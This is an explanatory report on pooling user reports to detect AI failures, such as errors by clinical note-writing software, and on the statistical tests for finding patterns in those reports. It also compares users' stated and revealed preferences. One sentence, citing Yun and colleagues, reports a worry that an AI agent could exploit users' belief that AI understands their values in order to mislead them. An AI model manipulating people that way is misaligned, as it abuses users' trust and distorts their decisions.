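In one of their examples, which is close to the doctor's complaint, a hospital collects comments from staff who use a note-writer, together with the drafts and the staff's edits. It finds that the product tends to make mistakes when patients must take medication on a schedule. The hospital then tells the developer and gives its doctors guidance on using the product. The affected population in this example includes only healthcare workers, so a patient who went home without instructions would have no way to report it. A hospital could include patients, but they would need a different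 form because most of them never see the draft.

What can be done with the reports depends partly on who administers the system. A developer knows when it changed the product and can repair it, but can also ignore or conceal the findings. A hospital cannot retrain the model, but it can change how its staff use the product and put pressure on the supplier. A charity or a government body can go to the press or to court, though it knows little beyond what the reports contain. Charities may also run out of money. Dai and colleagues mention UberCheats, a browser extension that won praise for helping to hold a company to account but no longer exists.

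They argue that incident databases don't meet their definition because the entries can concern any AI system and are mostly news events. At the time of writing, the latest entry in the AI Incident Database was about police in New Orleans using banned facial-recognition software. The harm was that the police used the software at all, not that it made a particular mistake. A thousand such entries would give a rough count of news stories by subject, but wouldn't describe how any single product behaves.

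Bug bounties collect individual reports about a particular system, but they usually don't meet the definition because the developer treats each report as a separate fault to fix and close. If forty doctors each reported a missing schedule, a bounty programme could resolve every report without anyone asking what the notes had in common. Dai and colleagues make an exception for at least one experimental bounty designed to find bias. They consider their framework narrower than flaw disclosure and expect it to use much of the same infrastructure.

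A system that handles complaints one at a time can miss trends across them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond, so individual customers get answers, which most AI users can't expect. But Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that followed from looking at the complaints together, although academics who did so found worrying trends. By contrast, staff of the US system for reporting vaccine side effects examine reports together, looking for problems that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine.

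Dai and colleagues knew of no public system for AI in mainstream use that meets their definition. The last component is the least certain, because nothing in the design can force a developer to act. Mozilla, for example, used a browser extension to gather evidence about videos that YouTube had recommended and people regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its recommendations as a result. The framework is also meant to give people affected by a system a say in it after release, which Dai and colleagues believe they deserve.

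### What doctors reported at one hospital

Jessica Dai, who led the work on aggregated reporting, also led the hospital study that inspired its note-writer example. Dai and colleagues examined comments that doctors typed between June 2024 and October 2025 into a note-writer made by the company Abridge. Doctors could choose whether to use the product, and each comment was about the note for a particular visit. The 467 comments, on 0.93% of the 50,123 visits, came from 55 of the 470 doctors. One doctor wrote 151 of them, almost a third.

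The researchers first used software that groups texts by similarity of meaning. They read through the groups and removed 77 comments about matters such as formatting or new features, as well as some that were mostly praise. Then they grouped the remaining 390 again:

| Subject of the comments | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Medication errors | 72 | 18.5% |
| Problems specific to sleep medicine | 67 | 17.2% |
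| Wording and references to patients | 61 | 15.6% |
| Missing parts of discussions, for example about surgery | 59 | 15.1% |
| Confusion about who said something or who was present | 37 | 9.5% |
| Formatting and organisation | 34 | 8.7% |
| The assessment and treatment plan | 32 | 8.2% |
| The history of the illness, with the plan | 28 | 7.2% |

The medication comments included the complaint about tapering instructions and others about misspelt drug names, wrong doses and invented details. The 18.5% is a share of the comments left after filtering, not the share of notes with a medication error. The filtering was rough, since the remaining "safety" comments include complaints about bullet points. Each comment went into only one group, and some comments in other groups also mentioned missing medication history.

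One determined person can have a large effect on the results. The row on sleep medicine, the second-largest problem in the table, appears to reflect a single specialist who sent a great many comments, including complaints that notes left out the sleep centre's phone number. Those problems may be real and worth fixing, but the row is not evidence that the product handles sleep medicine worse than other fields.

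The hospital system also sent a survey to doctors who used note-writers from several companies. It received 428 responses from 279 physicians, of whom 50 used Abridge. Some found the notes accurate and easy to edit. Others described invented diagnoses or examination findings, wrong vaccination records, or having to edit so much that the product added to their work. The survey asked for general impressions, so developers would still need the comments tied to individual visits to trace a fault.

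The researchers eventually want to build a system that automatically spots safety problems as they emerge. Their first study analysed the comments after the fact, and they report no product changes resulting from it. The study therefore covers the first two components of aggregated reporting better than the third.

### Setting the comments beside a count of errors

The August 2026 census by Fox and colleagues confirmed failures in 177 of 565 notes, or about one in three. It shows that note-writers can make many more errors than the number of comments might suggest, but it cannot show how many errors the doctors in the hospital study did not report. The researchers wrote some of the 142 consultations themselves and took the rest from existing collections, then ran them through the three products. No real patients were involved.

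The errors resemble some of the doctors' complaints. In one note, a dose of up to two paracetamol tablets became one tablet. In another, an emollient called Cetraben became cetirizine, an antihistamine. Problems with allergies and medication were the largest group, at 111 of the 618 verified findings (18%). The medication share of the hospital comments was very close to this, probably by coincidence, because the two studies divided errors into different categories.

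The overall rate depends on how strict the reviewer is. AI models proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 seemed important enough to review and 618 survived attempts to refute them. In a sample of the material, 9.3% of the candidates were confirmed under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, 28% to 97% of the sampled notes contained a failure. Two clinicians checked separate samples and agreed with 32 of the 33 verified findings they saw. They also judged all 13 rejected candidates mixed in with these to be genuine, which suggests that the strict standard leaves out real errors.

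The studies cannot be combined to calculate what share of faulty notes doctors reported. If one third of the 50,123 visits produced faulty notes, there would be about 16,700 of them, and 467 comments would mean that doctors reported fewer than 3%. But Fox and colleagues identify the products only by letter, so Abridge may not be one of them. They also tested most of the notes in August 2026, after the hospital's data ended, and the products had no access to patient records, which can supply names and dates in a real clinic. Without the invented identities and dates that a record might have prevented, the error rate falls from 31.3% to 24.8%. The doctors also commented on whatever bothered them, including things that would not count as errors in the census.

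To measure a reporting rate, the hospital would have to compare the drafts with the recordings for a random sample of its visits, using one written standard, and then count how many of the faulty notes had a comment attached. It would also need the doctors' edits to distinguish doctors who corrected an error without mentioning it from those who missed it.

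## From many reports to evidence of a pattern

Few organisations that collect reports will ever check a random sample of recordings against the notes. They have to work out what the reports alone can show, and a simple count shows very little. In this invented example, four clinics use the same note-writer, and each sends the developer 20 complaints about missing medication schedules:

| Clinic | Notes written | Notes missing a schedule | Correct reports | Mistaken reports | Total reports |
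|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| B | 10,000 | 200 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| C | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| D | 1,000 | 60 | 20, all from one doctor | 0 | 20 |

The note-writer leaves the schedule out of 10% of notes at clinic A, 6% at clinic D and 2% at clinics B and C. Clinic B sends as many reports as clinic A only because it writes ten times as many notes. At clinic C, half the reports come from doctors who overlooked a schedule that was in the note under another heading. At clinic D, all the reports come from one conscientious doctor who reports everything.

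If a clinic writes N notes, a share f of them have the fault, doctors report a faulty note with probability t, and they mistakenly report a sound one with probability u, then

$$\text{expected reports}=N\,[\,f\,t+(1-f)\,u\,]$$

A hospital knows N, but a charity collecting reports from the public usually doesn't. Neither knows f, t or u, and many combinations of the three produce the same count. Some false reports may also be deliberate. In their work on aggregated reporting, Dai and colleagues worry about people gaming such a system, the way crowds sometimes flood a product's page with hostile reviews.

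How willing people are to report failures can vary greatly with what they use a system for. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) examined posts in the main Reddit community for ChatGPT users. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 1,332 posts contained complaints about it, and at least 30.5% of these involved therapy, companionship or other emotional engagement. A separate study had estimated that such uses made up only about 2% of ChatGPT messages. The researchers take the gap as some evidence of how strongly the change affected these users. That seems reasonable, but people also post more when they are upset, so the gap can't show that GPT-5 failed these users more often than it failed programmers.

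Novelty also affects what people post. Posts about programming became less common over the three years, probably because people no longer found it remarkable that ChatGPT could program, or had moved to specialist communities.

One doctor wrote almost a third of the hospital comments. Very active reporters had less influence on Reddit, where the median user in the data posted once and only 32 of 89,346 users posted more than 50 times. An analyst can limit this influence by counting each person once, though this also discards information from a doctor who met the same fault 20 times.

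### Comparing shares of reports with shares of users

An analyst who cannot recover the failure rate may still be able to learn whether a system fails one group more often than others. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose comparing each group's share of the reports with its share of the people who could have reported. For a group G, write

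- $\mu_G^0$ for the group's share of everyone who uses or is subject to the system, which the analyst must know or estimate;
- $\mu_G$ for the group's share of the reports.

The test checks whether $\mu_G$ exceeds $\beta\mu_G^0$, where the analyst chooses the factor β. With β = 1.5, for example, it checks whether a group's share of reports is more than 1.5 times its share of users.

A group could exceed that threshold because the system harms it more or because its members report more. To separate the two, let Y mean that a person suffered the harm and R that they submitted a report. The *report-to-incidence ratio* is the number of reports per case of harm, for the whole population and for the group:

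$$\rho=\frac{P(R)}{P(Y)},\qquad \rho_G=\frac{P(R\mid G)}{P(Y\mid G)}$$

The quantity of interest is the group's *relative risk*, $RR_G=P(Y\mid G)/P(Y)$, which compares its rate of harm with the average. Bayes' rule and the two definitions above give

$$\frac{\mu_G}{\mu_G^0}=\frac{P(G\mid R)}{P(G)}=\frac{P(R\mid G)}{P(R)}=\frac{\rho_G\,P(Y\mid G)}{\rho\,P(Y)}=\frac{\rho_G}{\rho}\,RR_G$$

So a group's over-representation among the reports is its relative risk multiplied by its relative tendency to report. Suppose the left-hand side is at least β, and the group produces at most b times as many reports per case of harm as the population does. Dividing gives

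$$RR_G\ \ge\ \frac{\beta}{b}$$

Suppose that 20% of a hospital's consultations take place through an interpreter, and these produce 35% of the reports about its note-writing software. The over-representation is 35/20 = 1.75. If the hospital is confident that doctors file at most 25% more reports per fault after interpreted consultations, then b = 1.25 and the relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, which means the software fails at least 40% more often in these consultations than on average.

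But doctors may read notes of interpreted consultations more carefully because they expect trouble, and so catch and report more faults. If doctors might file 75% more reports per fault for these consultations, b is 1.75 and the bound falls to 1, so the same reports are compatible with the software working no worse for these patients than for anyone else. With b = 2 the bound is 0.875, so the software might be working better for them.

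The hospital cannot work out b from the reports. It could estimate b by checking a random sample of notes, but that sample would also give the relative risk directly. An estimate of b would still be useful for interpreting later reports, as long as reporting habits stayed much the same. Mistaken reports also count towards b, because R includes everyone who reports, whether or not anything went wrong.

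The test can miss two kinds of failure. If the system harms a group twice as often as average but its members are half as likely as average to report each case, the group's share of reports matches its share of users. Patients who never see their notes could easily be such a group. And if the note-writer leaves out schedules equally often for everybody, no group stands out, however bad the problem is.

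With stronger assumptions, the same comparison gives an absolute rate of harm. Let $\gamma^{T}$ be how often harmed members of the group report, and $\gamma^{F}$ how often unharmed members do, both as multiples of the average reporting rate. If $\gamma^{T}$ is larger than $\gamma^{F}$, then

$$P(Y\mid G)\ \ge\ \frac{\beta-\gamma^{F}}{\gamma^{T}-\gamma^{F}}$$

In Dai and colleagues' example, unharmed members of a group report at the average rate and harmed members at twice that rate. If the group is over-represented among reports by a factor of 1.5, its members must have suffered harm in at least half of all cases. Few organisations would know these two reporting rates well enough to rely on the result.

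### Why repeated checks need a different test

Chance alone will sometimes make a group look over-represented, and the risk of such a false alarm grows with every check. If an analyst repeats an ordinary test with a 5% risk of a false alarm as reports accumulate, the risk of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten evenly spaced checks. If the analyst keeps checking indefinitely, a false alarm becomes practically certain. Testing only once, at the end of the year, would keep the risk at 5%, but any real fault would continue to affect users until then.

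A sequential test lets the analyst check after every report and still keeps the total risk of a false alarm below a chosen limit. One version in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* works like a series of bets. The analyst starts with an imaginary pound and bets that the next report will come from the group. Suppose the group makes up 20% of users and β is 1.5, so the threshold is 30% of reports. In one possible bet, the money grows by 70% if the next report comes from the group and shrinks by 30% if it doesn't. If the group's true share of reports is exactly 30%, the analyst breaks even on average, because 0.3 × 1.7 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 1. If the share is smaller, the analyst loses money on average.

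So if the group is not over-represented, the analyst will rarely win much. A theorem published by the mathematician Jean Ville in 1939 shows that the chance of ever multiplying the money by ten in such a game is at most one in ten. An analyst who accepts a 10% risk of a false alarm can therefore raise the alarm when the pound becomes ten pounds, however many reports that takes. The full method adjusts the size of each bet according to the results so far. In its basic form, it also assumes that reports arrive independently, so an organised campaign of complaints could push the risk of a false alarm above 10%.

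Testing many groups creates a similar problem. With 29 groups and a 10% risk for each, the analyst could expect up to three false alarms even if no group were over-represented. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk by the number of groups, which here leaves about 0.34% for each. In the betting version, the pound must grow to 290 pounds instead of ten. Successful bets compound, however, and Dai and colleagues found that the correction caused relatively little delay in practice. The test tends to identify small groups later than larger ones that are over-represented by the same factor.

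### Results on vaccine and mortgage data

The researchers tried their method on reports to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), run by two US health agencies, the CDC and the FDA. It combines voluntary reports from patients with compulsory ones from manufacturers and health professionals. The researchers selected reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, and divided people into 29 overlapping groups by age and sex. They took each group's share of vaccinated people from government figures, estimating some combinations of age and sex from the separate totals for each.

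They set the permitted risk at 10% and tried values of β from 2 to 3. Every version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports, which would have raised the alarm between 22 February and 20 April 2021. Boys aged 12 to 17 followed after 241 to 612 reports, partly because regulators did not authorise vaccination for ages 12 to 15 until May. Later medical studies confirmed that young men had the highest risk.

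This shows that a few dozen reports can be enough when the difference between groups is large. But the researchers knew in hindsight to look at myocarditis, although doctors' published case studies had pointed to it by early 2021. The test also compares each group's share of reports with its share of vaccinations. It doesn't account for how often each group develops myocarditis without the vaccine, so it could not by itself show that the vaccine was the cause.

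The mortgage example was harder. Journalists had found racial disparities in American loan approvals in 2019, even among applicants in similar financial positions. Dai and colleagues used the loan records of three large lenders and defined harm as refusing an applicant whose debts were healthy relative to income. Nobody had collected complaints about these refusals, so the researchers simulated them in three ways. Refused applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to report in one version and the least likely in another. In the third, everyone who was refused reported. With 115 groups to test, the betting method needed these average numbers of reports before its first alarm:

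| β | Healthy applicants report most | Everyone refused reports | Healthy applicants report least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 2,714 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 9,977 | 4,629 |

The average number of reports needed to raise an alarm ranged from 60 to almost 30,000 across methods. The lowest averages came from an approximate test that counts reports and has a guaranteed error rate only when there are very many reports. A stricter counting test was slower than betting, and in one set of 100 trials it never raised an alarm within 40,000 reports.

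Alarms came sooner when the reports reflected the harm less accurately. Most complaints then came from applicants with poor finances, and the groups that the test flagged had generally suffered less of the harm the researchers were looking for. In one case, at β = 1.6, the approximate test flagged groups whose true relative risk averaged only 1.05. An analyst therefore can't treat a quick alarm as a sign of serious harm.

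The simulations also show how easily someone could choose b too low. To detect a relative risk of 1.2 with β = 1.8, the analyst has to assume that b is no more than 1.5. The largest true value of b was 1.4 when healthy applicants reported most, 2.3 when everyone reported, and 2.7 when healthy applicants reported least. If b is 2.7, a β of 1.8 guarantees only a relative risk of at least 0.67. The groups flagged at that β had average relative risks between 1.58 and 1.98, well above the guaranteed minimum, but a real analyst would not have the full loan records needed to know this.

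### Finding the pattern in what people write

Before comparing shares, someone has to decide which reports describe the same problem. A vaccine report names a symptom, but two doctors reporting the same AI failure may write "no taper" and "it left out how to come off the drug". Current methods typically convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Software then finds groups or recurring features. A language model names these and matches reports to the names, and people check the results.

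An older system called Deblinder left more of this to people. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) trained a model to detect whether people in photographs were wearing glasses. Its overall accuracy was above 99%. They showed some of its errors to paid online workers and collected 163 explanations of what might have gone wrong. Deblinder extracted key phrases such as "thin frames" and placed related phrases close together on a map. Ten people with machine learning experience explored the map. Seven suspected that the model struggled with thin, clear or rimless glasses, five with dark or tinted lenses, and four with covered eyes.

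The explanations were not enough to confirm any of these suspicions. The workers saw only photographs that the model had got wrong, so they couldn't know whether it handled most clear glasses correctly. They might also have blamed the wrong feature. If everyone with clear frames wore them low on the face, for example, the position could be the real cause. With Deblinder, a developer could test a suspicion by finding new photographs of people in clear glasses and counting the errors, or by darkening the frames in a misclassified photograph and seeing whether the model's answer changed.

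Cabrera and colleagues then retrained the model with 673 extra photographs based on the most common suspicions, including people with clear glasses or covered faces. For comparison, they trained one version with 644 ordinary extra photographs and another with 600 more from the original collection. The targeted photographs gave the best F1 score, which combines the share of the model's detections that are correct with the share of people wearing glasses that it finds, at almost every size of training set. The researchers plotted the improvement but gave no figures for it, and it shrank as the original training set grew to tens of thousands of images. The result supports using explanations of failures to choose training data, but the workers had not discovered the failures, since the researchers already knew which answers were wrong.

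Later systems handle far more text. Anthropic's Clio, which Dai and colleagues describe, groups conversations with Claude and has Claude label the groups. It covers general use of Claude and does not depend on users' complaints. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* applied similar ideas to 137,154 posts. Software identified 128 recurring features, and the researchers kept 86, removing generic ones and those about images or product releases. GPT-4.1-mini proposed a name for each feature and decided by a majority of three votes which posts had it. A post could have several features.

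The researchers found that posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and posts about companionship with it both became more common after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Only 364 posts had both labels, out of 2,253 about therapy and 2,926 about companionship. People who wrote about companionship were much more likely to complain of a recent decline in quality, while those who wrote about therapy were more likely to worry about privacy, so a developer who treated them as one group could easily have fixed the wrong problem.

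Dai and colleagues also tested whether anyone could have noticed the trend at the time. Their monitoring method, PuLSE, uses sequential tests to detect when a feature becomes more common and when the existing features no longer describe new posts well. When the features no longer fit, it learns a new set. When applied to the old posts in order, PuLSE would have raised an alert about therapy on 29 October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged a problem. It would never have raised one using only the features learned from ChatGPT's first 16 weeks, because they captured the subject too poorly.

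The researchers chose to monitor posts about therapy after they knew the topic mattered. Posts thanking ChatGPT would have set off an alert at about the same time, and it is unclear whether anyone would have considered that important. The study also ends at the alert and does not retrain a model, so Deblinder still shows more clearly how written reports can become new training data.

A language model makes errors when it labels posts, so someone has to read a sample of the posts it rejected as well as those it accepted. In the check of the MANDATE classification, for example, the model's labels were usually right, but it missed about a third of the failures. This would not affect the comparison of shares if the model missed the same proportion in every group. But if it missed a larger share of the complaints written in a particular dialect, those users would appear to report less than they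 do, and the analyst would have to allow for this in b.

### What pooled evidence changed

Finding patterns in VAERS depends on someone looking at the reports together. Analysts have discovered several side effects by comparing the reports with past rates. Individual doctors noticed the first cases of myocarditis, but later analysis of the reports was needed to show that young men were most at risk, even though the database already included age and sex. Once analysts find a pattern, the agencies can commission further research, inform the public or change vaccination guidance.

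Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, had no comparable power over YouTube. In 2020 and 2021, it used a browser extension called RegretsReporter to study the videos people regretted watching on the site. According to Dai and colleagues, the study found that YouTube's own recommendations accounted for a disproportionate number of these videos, including some that broke the site's rules, and that people who did not speak English were worst affected. The volunteers chose to install the extension, so they may not have been typical viewers. But YouTube could no longer treat each complaint as one person's bad luck. YouTube never said whether it changed anything, so Mozilla's influence on the recommendations remains unknown.

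FairFare avoids some of the problems of complaints by collecting drivers' complete records. In Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FairFare*, researchers worked with a Colorado union that wanted to know how much of each fare Uber kept. Drivers had previously had to ask passengers what they paid, and risked losing access to the app if a passenger complained. With FairFare, a driver connects their Uber account and the software retrieves every ride it can, good or bad. It then calculates the platform's share of the fare, excluding tips:

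$$\text{take rate}=\frac{\text{platform fees}}{\text{rider's price}-\text{tips}}\times 100$$

The union recruited 45 drivers, whose records covered 76,625 rides between 2017 and 2024. Uber's average share was 30%. Participating drivers considered 21% fair and guessed that Uber took 55%. The true figure for them was 33%, so they were right that Uber kept more than they thought fair but greatly overestimated how much. Complete records let the researchers calculate an average across all the recorded rides, which they could not have done from complaints alone. But the drivers were volunteers, recruited through a union, so the average may not hold for Colorado drivers in general.

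Extreme cases were more useful politically than the average. Union organisers valued examples of rides on which Uber had kept 80% or more of the fare, because these showed an injustice that an average of 30% hid. Such examples show that very high take rates occur, but not how common they are.

The union had failed to get a transparency bill passed in 2023, and some organisers blamed their lack of data to set against the companies' own. In June 2024 Colorado's governor signed a later transparency bill, Senate Bill 24-75. Dai and colleagues credit FairFare with a direct effect on legislation. The evidence for this is mainly the opinion of two organisers, who said that the data had helped them negotiate and had influenced the bill's wording. Calacci and colleagues could not trace any particular phrase in the law to the data.

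The law sets no limit on the take rate and no minimum pay, because the companies also had a say in the text. It requires the companies to show drivers and passengers what the passenger paid and what the driver received for each ride, but drivers have to calculate the company's share themselves.

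## What users say they want, and what their choices show

A developer with good evidence that its note-writing software omits medication schedules still has to decide what the notes should contain. It can ask doctors what they want or watch which notes they accept. The two methods often give different answers, and doctors might give a third answer if they thought about the question for longer.

### Three kinds of preference

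A *stated preference* is what a person says they want, and a *revealed preference* is what their choices suggest they want. A *considered preference* is one that a person still holds after reflection, ideally with knowledge of the relevant facts and likely consequences.

What a user says she wants, what she chooses, and what she wants after reflection can all differ. Suppose a doctor says in a hospital survey that she wants complete notes that record everything she and the patient discussed. After each clinic, the software offers her a long draft and a short one, and nine times out of ten she signs the short one. A month later, she reviews her notes with the colleague who covers for her. He liked the short notes until a patient rang about reducing a dose and he couldn't tell what she had advised. She decides she wants short notes, but with every step recorded when a treatment changes. The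 developer could not have inferred that rule from her survey answer or her choices.

Her new preference isn't necessarily the right one. She formed it after talking with a colleague who had suffered from missing detail, and a colleague who was tired of scrolling might have led her to a different preference. Whoever arranges the reflection decides which facts and whose problems the person hears about.

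The doctor's goal of safe cover on Fridays doesn't change, and neither does the value behind it, her patients' safety. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) distinguishes values from beliefs, which are what a person takes to be true. The doctor may have signed the short drafts because she believed the schedule was stored elsewhere in the record. Correcting that belief would change her preference but not her values.

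A person from South Korea interviewed for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* had talked more with Claude while a friendship was strained, and lost the friend. They later called this "a stupid choice" and said they should have talked to the friend. At the time, their heavy use of Claude would have looked like approval.

### Asking, watching and influencing

People can say things that no choice would show. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) points out that a choice between two responses doesn't show why someone preferred one, how strongly, or whether they were thinking of themselves or of the public. A choice also can't express a wish that neither response meets. If both drafts omit the schedule, choosing between them can't show that the doctor wants it. Some choices reflect nothing that the person cares about, like those of the shoppers who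 mostly picked the stockings on the far right.

People leave things out when they describe what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, imagine a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent books a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out if they had thought of it. The agent might have avoided this mistake by looking at the traveller's past bookings.

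People may also describe their own habits inaccurately. In a trial with 1,250 professionals, Anthropic (2025) found that 65% described AI's main role in their work as collaborating on tasks and 35% as doing tasks for them. In its separate records of Claude conversations, the figures were 47% and 49%. The professionals may have been flattering themselves, but Anthropic lists other explanations, including that they were different people from those in the records, and that they may have used other products or reworked Claude's output after the conversation ended. The problem is clearer among the trial's 125 creative professionals, who all wanted to stay in control of their work. Many of them nevertheless described moments when the AI had made the creative decisions, and one artist attributed 60% of the ideas to AI.

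Both methods assume that the preference exists before anyone looks for it, which survey researchers have reason to doubt. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, warn that ready-made answers can introduce ideas a person had not considered, and so distort the opinion they are supposed to measure. Open questions reduce this problem, but any follow-up still directs the person's attention. A Japanese student discussing Claude's influence told Anthropic's interviewer that "even what I just said doesn't feel like my own opinion".

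If asking about a preference partly forms it, a developer can't collect preferences without having some influence on them. The developer can still vary the wording and order of the questions and see which answers stay the same. Influence can also improve an answer. The doctor's rule about treatment changes took shape during a conversation and was better informed as a result. A reasonable check is whether the person would stand by the answer if they knew how the question was asked and what it left out.

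### An experiment with lotteries

Ellis and Huang compared stated and revealed preferences in a study of 267 American adults recruited online in early 2026. Each person first made 13 choices between two lotteries. A lottery was a set of possible payments with a probability for each. The person then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf, and could still see their earlier choices while writing. They then made 13 new choices between similar lotteries. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received only the first 13 choices, another received only the instructions, and each predicted the 13 new choices. People had a reason to write useful instructions because their bonus payment could depend on either agent's decisions.

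| What Claude knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices from "easy" pairs | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Claude scored about three percentage points higher with the choices than with the instructions, a difference of less than half a question out of 13. But it scored 65% with no information, so the instructions added six points and the choices added nine. A standard economic model fitted to the same 13 choices reached 75%, so Claude used them about as well as the model did.

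Two choices did as well as the whole set of instructions, but only if both came from "hard" pairs or both came from "behavioral" pairs. In hard pairs, the lotteries were closer or more complicated. Behavioral pairs test for a well-known departure from economic theory. In an easy pair, one lottery is better in every respect or pays much more on average, so a person's choice is weak evidence of their preferences.

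In expected utility theory, a person weighs the value $u$ of each prize by its probability. Suppose winning nothing has value zero, and someone prefers a certain prize $M$ to a chance $p$ of a larger prize $H$. Multiplying both chances by the same fraction $r$ should change nothing:

$$u(M)>p\,u(H)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad r\,u(M)>r\,p\,u(H)$$

Someone who prefers a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one should, to be consistent, still prefer the smaller prize when both chances are cut to a quarter, making them 25% and 20%. Many people switch to the larger prize. Each reversal of this general kind in a person's first 13 choices was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 points for the agent given that person's instructions and 2.6 points for the agent given their choices. Among people with no reversals, the two agents did about equally well. Ellis and Huang suggest that the preferences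 of people who reverse have more dimensions and are harder to put into words.

The instructions seem to have fallen short because people included too little useful information. They averaged 239 characters, while the descriptions Claude wrote from the same people's choices averaged 1,546. Text can evidently carry nearly all the information in the choices. But Claude inferred its descriptions from what people did, so this doesn't show that they knew their own preferences and merely failed to express them. A product could show people such a description and let them correct it, which Ellis and Huang did not try.

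The averages hide large differences between people. Choices were the better guide for 46% of them and instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. Each person had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate, 56% picked it, which is not reliably better than chance. If a settings menu offered "learn from what I do" and "follow what I write", many users would therefore pick the option that works worse for them.

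The main results were similar when Ellis and Huang replaced Claude with GPT-5.4. But when the models had both a user's written instructions and information about the user's habits, and the two pointed to different choices, Claude sided with the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang think this difference fits how the two companies train their models. If so, a developer may already have set how much weight a model gives a user's words relative to their habits, without the user knowing.

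### How far lotteries resemble other tasks

The experiment scored both agents on how well they predicted people's choices. That is a fair test if people choose what they want, but it can't show whether to trust their words or their choices when the two conflict. For example, someone trying to gamble less might write "avoid risks" and then take one, and the agent that followed the instruction would lose a point. Ellis and Huang say the person's true preference may be unclear in such cases, which they leave to future research.

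Lotteries are also unusually simple. Each question had two options that differed only in payments and probabilities, and the new questions resembled the old ones. Two medical notes can differ in length, order, tone, headings and what they leave out. If a doctor twice prefers the shorter note, she may like its length, its bullet points or the omission of a particular detail. A developer would need many more choices to tell which. Complete instructions would also be harder to write, so the experiment doesn't show which method would work better for medical notes.

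People also overlook errors when they choose between written answers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale looked at 50 conversations from PRISM, a project in which people chatted with language models and picked the responses they preferred. Twelve of the responses they examined made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but a reward model trained on those choices would have learned to prefer the errors.

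### What people write when asked once

The same project had surveyed its participants in advance about what they wanted. They were 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers living in 75 countries. The instructions were to imagine telling a language model how to behave, and to write two to five sentences on the traits it should show and the behaviour they didn't want to see.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted the answers by the values they expressed. Truthfulness was the most common, appearing in 49% of answers, followed by a mixture of helpfulness and friendliness in 23%. People who asked for truth meant different things by it. Some wanted sourced facts, preferably ones that experts agree on. Others wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, and a few wanted facts that are unpopular or that they thought "political correctness" suppressed. These people would want different answers to a disputed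 medical question. One participant asked about the safety of COVID vaccines, received correct replies and regarded them as propaganda.

On some subjects people wanted opposite things. Of the 229 who mentioned whether a model should seem human, 57% were in favour, 33% were against and the rest had mixed feelings. Of those who raised restrictions on harmful content, 65% were in favour and 23% against. Many answers also came with conditions, such as that a model should never sound human "unless otherwise asked", or should behave differently with children. When a user clicks on one of two responses, the click doesn't record these opinions or the conditions attached to them.

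Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe the answers, which averaged 40 words, as "top of mind". The survey had about 20 questions, and the typical person finished it in 13 minutes. What people wrote probably depended on what they could remember and what they had recently come across in the news or in their own use of AI. They may also have left out things chatbots already do well because they take them for granted. Only 2% asked for privacy, for example, but the other 98% may care about it too. When Anthropic's interviewer later asked a different group how AI might develop in ways they would dislike, 13.1% brought up surveillance or privacy.

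Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale recommend asking people directly about particular values and telling them the trade-offs. They cite research in which making a model warmer also made it less accurate. If someone who asked for a chatbot that is both affectionate and always right were told this, they would have to say which matters more, and their answer would be closer to a considered preference.

### Interviews run by a language model

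Unlike a form, a language model can ask people what they mean by "truthful". In 2023, Belinda Li and colleagues had language models question people about a task before attempting it, either by asking open questions or by giving them borderline cases to judge. The answers often showed what people wanted better than instructions they wrote unaided. Later researchers applied the idea to preferences that are harder to describe. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (2026), a model interviews people about their taste in pictures to predict their judgements. The researchers also asked participants whether the process had given them a clearer idea of their own taste, which allows for the possibility that the interview changes the taste it measures.

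A model can also infer what matters to people without asking. In the study by Yun and colleagues, 20 people messaged a chatbot for a month. An AI then used the conversations to predict their answers to a standard values questionnaire. Its predictions matched their answers moderately well overall, but it overestimated how much they valued independence and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Participants complained that it gave too much weight to things they had mentioned in passing. Even so, 13 of the 20 ended the study convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues worry that an agent could exploit that impression to mislead people.

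Anthropic uses a version of Claude, called Anthropic Interviewer, to interview users for its research. According to Anthropic, researchers set the goals of a study, and Claude drafts an interview guide that they revise. Claude then conducts each interview, adapting its follow-up questions to the answers. Finally, it looks for themes and telling quotations across the transcripts, and researchers check and interpret the results.

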